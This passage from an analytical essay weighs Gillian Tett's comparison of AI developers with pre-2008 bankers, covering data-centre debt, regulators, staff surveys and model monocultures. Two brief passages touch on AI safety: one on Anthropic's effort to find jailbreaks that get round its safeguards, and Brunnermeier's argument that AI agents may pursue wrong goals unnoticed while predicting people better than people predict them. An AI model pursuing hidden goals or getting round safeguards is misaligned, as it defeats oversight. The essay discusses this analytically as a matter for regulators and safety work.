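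She also gave some grounds for optimism. She said Microsoft had become the world's second-largest employer of anthropologists, so some understanding of people was going into its products. She praised Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online misinformation, for studying how different groups use technology. She hoped universities would bring social scientists and computer scientists together.

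By the standard Tett set in 2022, however, what employers ask anthropologists to study matters more than how many they hire. Goldberg's research is about users, and a company could employ hundreds of people to do work like this without anyone examining what its own executives take for granted.

Tett returned to the culture of AI developers in December 2024, in *We need to think again about what the 'A' in AI signifies*, another column that The Irish Times reprinted. She urged readers to think beyond "Silicon Valley's cultural frame", citing the academics Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who say that English-speaking people and organisations have dominated the debate. Her main example was Japan, where the public has long been friendlier to robots. She gave several reasons:

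- Japan is short of workers, and many Japanese people are wary of filling the gap with immigrants.
- While Hollywood was making *The Terminator*, Japanese audiences were watching *Astro Boy*, whose robots are benign.
- *Astro Boy*'s creator, Osamu Tezuka, thought that the Shinto religion made robots easier to accept because it draws no sharp line between living and lifeless things.

Tett told Macfarlane that she reported from Japan for five years from 1997, during its banking crisis. Japanese banks traditionally either lent cheaply or refused to lend, whereas American bankers thought it obvious that riskier borrowers should pay more. She concluded that financial systems are "an expression of culture", though many financiers talk about markets as if they worked the same way everywhere.

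The column is mostly about public attitudes rather than AI developers. Tett says these attitudes can change quickly. In 2017, researchers including Ken Anderson, an anthropologist at Intel, found that Chinese consumers accepted facial recognition for everyday tasks such as banking, but Americans did not. Apple put it on the iPhone that year, and Americans soon got used to it.

The column does not mention 2008. Bankers before the crisis were too confident about their inventions, whereas Tett suggests here that people in English-speaking countries may be more afraid of AI than they need to be, partly because of the films they grew up with.

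### Debt, cyberattacks and regulators

By October 2025 Tett was also worried about how companies were paying for AI. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Yes: AI Is a Bubble*, wrote that she was "sounding the alarm" about two changes in the funding of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. More of the money was coming from debt, and some from suppliers. In vendor financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales look healthy, but they depend partly on its own cash. Funding AI in these ways could lead to a financial crisis even if the AI works perfectly. Of the AI subjects Tett has discussed, this is the closest to her old speciality of hidden borrowing.

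She mentioned data-centre debt again in a May 2026 *Financial Times* column, *Humans still matter more than AI in finance*. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had just warned that data centres could default on their loans, which come mostly from private lenders rather than banks. It also warned about herding, false outputs from models, and reliance on a few cloud companies, which financial regulators do not oversee. Tett wrote that financiers' most immediate worry was cyberattacks. Senior US officials had met them to discuss Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic.

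Most of the column is about how finance uses AI. Tett reports on a survey by the Judge Business School at Cambridge, which covered 628 finance companies, AI companies and regulators around the world. She notes that she works at the university but had no part in the research.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Private-sector finance groups that use AI | 81% |
| Private-sector finance groups adopting AI agents | about half |
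| Respondents reporting higher profits from AI | 40% |
| Respondents reporting no change in profits | 43% |
| Large financial groups that struggle to measure AI's value | 76% |
| Respondents expecting job losses in the sector | about a quarter |

Most of the finance groups used models from outside suppliers, and OpenAI was by far the most common. This supports Tett's 2023 prediction about concentration. But the firms used AI overwhelmingly for back-office work, so the survey gives less reason to fear that AI traders will soon all sell at once. A failure or a cyberattack at a shared supplier could still disrupt many banks at the same time.

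The survey also found that regulators were adopting AI at half the rate of the companies they oversee. Tett infers that regulators know correspondingly less about it, and calls this worrying. The inference is plausible, but an institution can use a tool without understanding its risks, as UBS did with super-senior tranches.

Tett advised finance companies to hire people who are comfortable with AI and can think critically. A New York financier had told her that his 2025 summer interns, who had grown up with AI, seemed brilliant until senior colleagues questioned them and found their ideas shallow. His firm offered jobs to fewer of them and began looking for more humanities students.

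In July 2026 she was more hopeful. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published that month's column in Arabic as *هل ينجح الذكاء الاصطناعي في إزالة «الوحل الإداري»؟* ("Can AI clear away 'administrative sludge'?"). Tett suggests that AI could find duplicated and outdated financial rules. She cites San Francisco as a model, where a team working with Stanford University used AI to search a municipal code of 16 million words. She acknowledges that AI could invent things or impose standards that are too rigid, and says humans must stay in charge.

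Tett opens *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?*, a September 2026 column carried by The Straits Times, by asking whether AI could "spark a financial crisis". Investors feared a fall in AI shares or defaults on data-centre debt, while many people at that week's United Nations meetings were more worried about cyberattacks on financial markets. Bill Gates told her that AI was by far the most dangerous technology anyone had invented.

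Most of the column, which Al Bayan translated as *كيف يمكننا مواجهة المخاطر المالية للذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, is about regulators who are building their own AI agents. About 300 teams had submitted ideas to a competition in Cambridge, run by an initiative that Tett advises. Some agents tracked capital flows, and others looked for fraud or security flaws. Tett drew three lessons: regulators cannot wait for new laws and must use the powers they have, they may have to monitor what models do because they cannot fully explain how the models work, and they need to build AI tools themselves to understand them.

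The obstacles she describes resemble the silos in her account of finance. Agustín Carstens, who used to run the Bank for International Settlements, told the meeting that most of the financial threats from AI lie outside central banks' remit. Banks' dependence on cloud companies is one example, although the Bank of England has promised to supervise those companies. Tett calls for regulators to stop working in isolation from one another. She does not mention 2008, but the crisis illustrates a risk in her second lesson, since anyone who had judged super-senior tranches by their results would have seen nothing wrong with them for years.

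### What she has argued and what readers must infer

Tett has argued that AI could cause a financial crisis. The possible causes she describes include herding, a fault at a shared supplier, a cyberattack and defaults on data-centre debt, and she cites regulators who share her concerns. Her argument does not depend on who builds AI, because even a diverse and self-critical group of developers could sell the same model to every bank. It does not depend on the 2008 crisis either, which she never mentions in her 2023 and 2026 columns.

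Tett has said much less to support the claim that AI developers share the blind spots of bankers before 2008. The parallel appears in a college's summary of one lecture and, for technology companies in general, in an interviewer's paraphrase. Her remarks on AI include no study of its developers comparable to her reporting on the bankers. She does not say which subjects developers avoid or name a danger they miss because they are so similar to one another, so readers have to infer these from her account of the banks.

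Gensler and Bailey offer one way to connect the two claims. Axios quotes them as saying that few people can build deep learning models and that these people "tend to have fairly similar backgrounds", with strong ties among those who trained together. If similar people build similar models, a narrow profession could itself cause herding. Tett quoted the paper in 2023, but not this part. Gensler and Bailey were writing about finance rather than AI companies, but the Cambridge survey suggests that the distinction is fading, since most financial firms now get their models from outside suppliers.

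## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The two industries are alike in several ways. In each, a small group of people with similar training built something that outsiders could not easily check, made a lot of money from it and expected it to do good. Regulators understood it less well than its makers did. Much of the economy depended on three rating agencies and a handful of guarantors before 2008, and now depends on a handful of AI companies. If these conditions helped bankers to miss a danger, they could also help AI developers to miss one, though Tett has made only part of this argument herself.

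The best argument against the comparison is that bankers thought their invention made the system safer, while many AI developers say theirs could be catastrophic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. If developers see a danger and carry on, their failing fits the incentives account of 2008 better than Tett's account of blind spots.

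### Do people discuss the dangers?

Few officials publicly questioned credit derivatives before 2008, whereas officials today are much more outspoken about AI. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), published a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. According to the FSB (2026), his most immediate concern was that advanced AI models would make cyberattacks more dangerous. He also warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares when prices and optimism about AI were high, which could worsen a market fall.

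*AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey's warning that the risks "will not respect national borders". Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that Bailey thought many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models and worried about the financial sector's dependence on a few technology companies. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, has argued that AI could trigger financial crises and called for controls modelled on Cold War arms treaties, according to The Next Web (2026).

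Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act*, in the trade publication The Paypers (2026). A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. By comparison, Merrill Lynch's investors did not know about billions of dollars of its mortgage-related securities.

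Anthropic also publishes safety goals. In February 2026 it aimed to become as good at finding "jailbreaks", or ways round a model's safeguards, as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Publication is of limited use unless someone outside the company can check the results. Investors in CDOs also had documents, and Tett asked in 2006 whether they had read the fine print.

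Loud debate about some dangers can also leave others undiscussed, and the slow effect of AI on its users may be one of them. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would eliminate jobs and 56% feared cognitive dependency, meaning that people would come to rely on AI to think for them. Like the debt markets that newspapers ignored before 2008, such dependency has no single event or culprit to report. But the survey measured public fears, so it doesn't show that developers avoid the subject. Developers are not completely silent about it either, since Anthropic asked the question and published the answer.

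The contracts that finance data centres are a better candidate for such a blind spot. *Progress and peril* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) warns that their terms are "typically poorly disclosed" and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once. Like CDOs, these contracts are technical, rather dull and probably convenient for some of those involved. But the warning appears in the annual report of a leading international institution, so the subject is being discussed, even though it is badly documented.

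Any neglected risk found in published documents is one that somebody already discusses. Tett got around this problem by counting newspaper articles and watching the bankers in Nice. A researcher could repeat the count for AI fairly easily, but would need to do fieldwork inside the companies to learn what developers omit when they talk to each other.

### How closed is the group?

Some evidence of how AI developers differ from everyone else comes from Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions about AI. According to a Korean summary on a software forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differences in expectations of AI progress by 2030"), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered in August 2026.

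| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (US figure: workers only) | 5% | over half |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 (US figure: workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US figure: people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
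| Median US economic growth in 2030 when the answers are fed into Anthropic's economic model | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was much the same. The researchers conclude that the groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market.

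On its own, the gap is weak evidence of a blind spot. It cannot show which group is right, and the staff may know more. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. The survey does show that nine in ten of the staff who responded agree on a very uncertain forecast. A closed group might produce that agreement, but so might a varied group of people who had all seen the same evidence. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to survey well-informed people who do not work for AI companies.

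A wider comparison suggests that the gap is not unique to Anthropic. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes an annual review of AI, found that 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. On medical care, the figures were 84% of experts and 44% of the public. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. This is closer to what Tett saw in finance, because here the insiders are more confident than the public that their technology will do good. But the experts agreed with the public that AI would harm elections and personal relationships.

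Anthropic's staff also work in a very unusual place. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. People who see this every day may expect other workplaces to follow. They could be right, but the specialists who rated mortgage CDOs made this kind of error when they applied assumptions from company debt, which they knew well, to a market they did not know.

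Donald MacKenzie, whose interviews with credit specialists are some of the best evidence on 2008, has since turned to studying AI. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie 2026) describes a belief, shared by many AI builders, that neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, keep improving as they get bigger. For decades most AI researchers thought neural networks unpromising. Then in 2012 a network called AlexNet, running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40% below its best conventional rival's. The computing power used to train leading models has since grown four- to fivefold each year. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the founders had a "religious, level of belief" that the improvement would not stop.

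This belief resembles the founding story Tett heard from the bankers, but AI researchers have tested theirs much more thoroughly. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that its language models got steadily better at predicting the next word as the team increased the models' size, training data and computing power. The rating agencies had no comparable record for mortgage-backed securities. Members of the group also disagree about the future. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that the supply of human-written data is running out, because "we have but one internet". MacKenzie thinks the pattern of improvement could break down but deserves to be taken seriously.

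MacKenzie's main concern is cost. Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in spending produces the same improvement. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion costs an extra $9 billion, and the next equal improvement costs an extra $90 billion. MacKenzie suggests that companies accept these diminishing returns partly because they expect the winner to take most of the market and partly because they hope a small improvement will suddenly produce a far more powerful kind of AI. He does not compare AI developers with the CDO specialists, but Tett might be interested in a gap in the reasoning. The 2020 results can be used to predict how accurate a larger model will be, but not whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of building it.

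The group has also become less united. Nolan reports a culture clash at Anthropic, now a public company worth $1 trillion, and a bitter split with the safety movement that helped to create it. Those involved include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and people hoping to gain from the stock market listing. Such open quarrels suggest that the group does not all think alike. If the critics leave, though, those who remain may think more alike, and they will have shareholders to satisfy.

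### When talking does not help

A CDO was complicated, but anyone with the loan data and an estimate of correlation could in principle calculate what it would do, and specialists could debate the estimate. AI developers cannot explain their own models in this way.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier made this difference the centre of a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) starts from the ordinary problem of asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other does not. For example, a borrower may know that she is about to lose her job when the bank does not. But the bank understands what losing a job means, so it can ask her employer or demand security for the loan.

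The problem Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding is more serious. An AI agent learns its own way of representing the world, and people may be unable to translate its decisions into ideas they have. When a model rejects a loan application, engineers can record every number that passed through it and may be able to say which changes would have altered the result, but they often cannot reliably explain the decision. The agent, however, has learned from vast amounts of human writing and can predict people better than they can predict it. People also cannot fully specify or check an agent's goals, so they may not notice if it is pursuing the wrong ones.

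Tett's remedies for silos address the ordinary problem, in which some people know what others don't. The UBS offices could have compared their positions, and the mortgage and CDO specialists could have explained to each other what they were missing. Brunnermeier accepts that communication and monitoring can deal with this kind of ignorance, because the two sides already share a picture of the world. With an AI agent, a bank could bring together every department and the engineers who built the model, and still find that nobody could explain the agent's behavior.

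He therefore proposes defences that do not rely on understanding the agents. Regulators would divide up markets so that people could still trade if the AI systems failed, and central banks would follow simpler and blunter rules. He calls the scenario extreme and his proposals speculative, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. Ann Saphir of Reuters reports that central bankers at the conference found the paper useful but were more concerned with immediate questions. The paper is about AI traders outwitting human traders and central banks, so it supports the claim that AI could disrupt finance but has little bearing on whether AI developers resemble bankers.

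The economist Raghuram Rajan, who responded to the paper at the conference, doubted that the problem was entirely new. In his slides, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether people are any easier to explain than AI. Finance already has ways of dealing with behaviour it cannot explain, such as requiring traders to put up collateral and banks to hold capital. This is a strong point, since capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. The banks that held super-senior tranches in 2007 needed more capital whether or not they understood the tranches. Collateral has its own dangers, as AIG found when its customers all demanded it at once.

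Rajan also asks whether the greater danger is that AI systems will all act alike. To see how likely this is, he asked three chatbots to improve the opening of "Mary had a little lamb". ChatGPT and Claude both wrote verses whose second line began "Whose fleece was", while Gemini wrote prose. Rajan thinks variety among models makes it harder for them to coordinate. But one nursery rhyme is weak evidence, and Kim found that models often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to be less optimistic.

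Some of the opacity is less deep. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. The information is in plain language, but there is too much of it, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents. Better communication may well help with this problem, as it might have helped at UBS.

### Where the losses would fall

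In 2008, losses spread because banks had borrowed heavily against the same kinds of asset and relied on the same guarantors. The debt that pays for data centres could spread losses in the same way. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, tested this possibility in a working paper and summarised the results in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. He first mapped who had lent what. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their building out of income. They issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone.

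| Type of AI infrastructure debt | Hepp's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans for particular data centres and projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Loans to specialist computing firms, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

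Hepp then imagined a severe shock in which AI-related shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion, a figure he chose as an illustration, not a forecast. He estimated that losses on debt would be far smaller, at $60 billion to $140 billion, because a data centre with a sound tenant can keep paying its lenders while share prices fall. He found that the first losses would fall on private-credit funds and similar vehicles, and so on the pension plans, endowments and some insurers whose money is in them. Banks mostly hold safer claims. He concludes that this is not a repeat of 2008, when the losses were concentrated in banks that had borrowed heavily.

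The way lenders fund themselves supports Hepp. Many do not depend on short-term borrowing, so their creditors cannot all demand their money back within days, as AIG's customers did. Hepp expects losses to emerge slowly, through failed refinancings and lower valuations. But his reassurance about banks rests partly on their holding senior claims, as did the confidence of UBS and Citigroup. Senior claims are safe only if the junior ones are large enough to absorb losses that arrive together. Hepp warns that investments in shares, property and private loans may look diversified and still depend on the same demand for AI computing. In his working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), he writes that long-term contracts raise companies' values, higher values let them borrow more, and the borrowing pays for more building. Doubts about the contracts would reverse this process.

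One deal looks much like the arrangements of 2007. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall on the debt. Since Broadcom's own business depends on AI chips, it would probably have to pay when it could least afford to. Hepp compares Broadcom's guarantee with those that bond insurers gave on structured credit before 2008, and AIG's swaps had a similar weakness.

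The BIS is more worried than Hepp. It describes circular financing between AI firms and the chip makers and cloud companies that invest in them, much like the vendor financing that alarmed Tett in 2025. It warns that a collapse in AI investment could be "similarly disruptive" to the 2008 crisis and the market panic of March 2020 if it made lenders nervous about companies in general. Some private-credit funds open to small investors have already had to sell assets to repay investors who wanted to withdraw, a less quiet process than Hepp expects. BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) were calmer earlier in the year, judging the risks to financial stability "moderate" in *Financing the AI boom*. The ECB also thinks private credit alone is currently unlikely to threaten the whole financial system, though insurers and pension funds could suffer if the trouble spread to other markets.

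These views can be reconciled, because Hepp counts the losses on AI debt itself, while the BIS considers what happens if fear spreads beyond it. Fear spreads more easily when nobody knows who is exposed, as in September 2008, and the figures for banks' exposure are still poor. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites an FSB figure of about $220 billion for banks' direct credit lines to private credit, and commercial estimates of $270 billion to $500 billion. The comparison holds best on this uncertainty about exposure, which concerns lenders and borrowers more than the culture of AI developers.

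Harm from the AI systems themselves need not involve debt. For example, trouble at a shared supplier could hit banks that owe each other nothing. The BIS wants supervisors to find out which models firms use so they can spot exposures that move together. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns that "model monocultures", in which everyone relies on similar models, make financial distress more likely.

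The remedy would also be different. The US government could stop AIG's failure from spreading by lending it money, because AIG owed money. A loan would not repair a faulty model, so the banks using it would need another model to switch to, or staff who still knew how to do the work without one. Brunnermeier, who gives the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 as an example of dependency on AI, wants regulators' stress tests to cover this kind of failure as well as financial losses.
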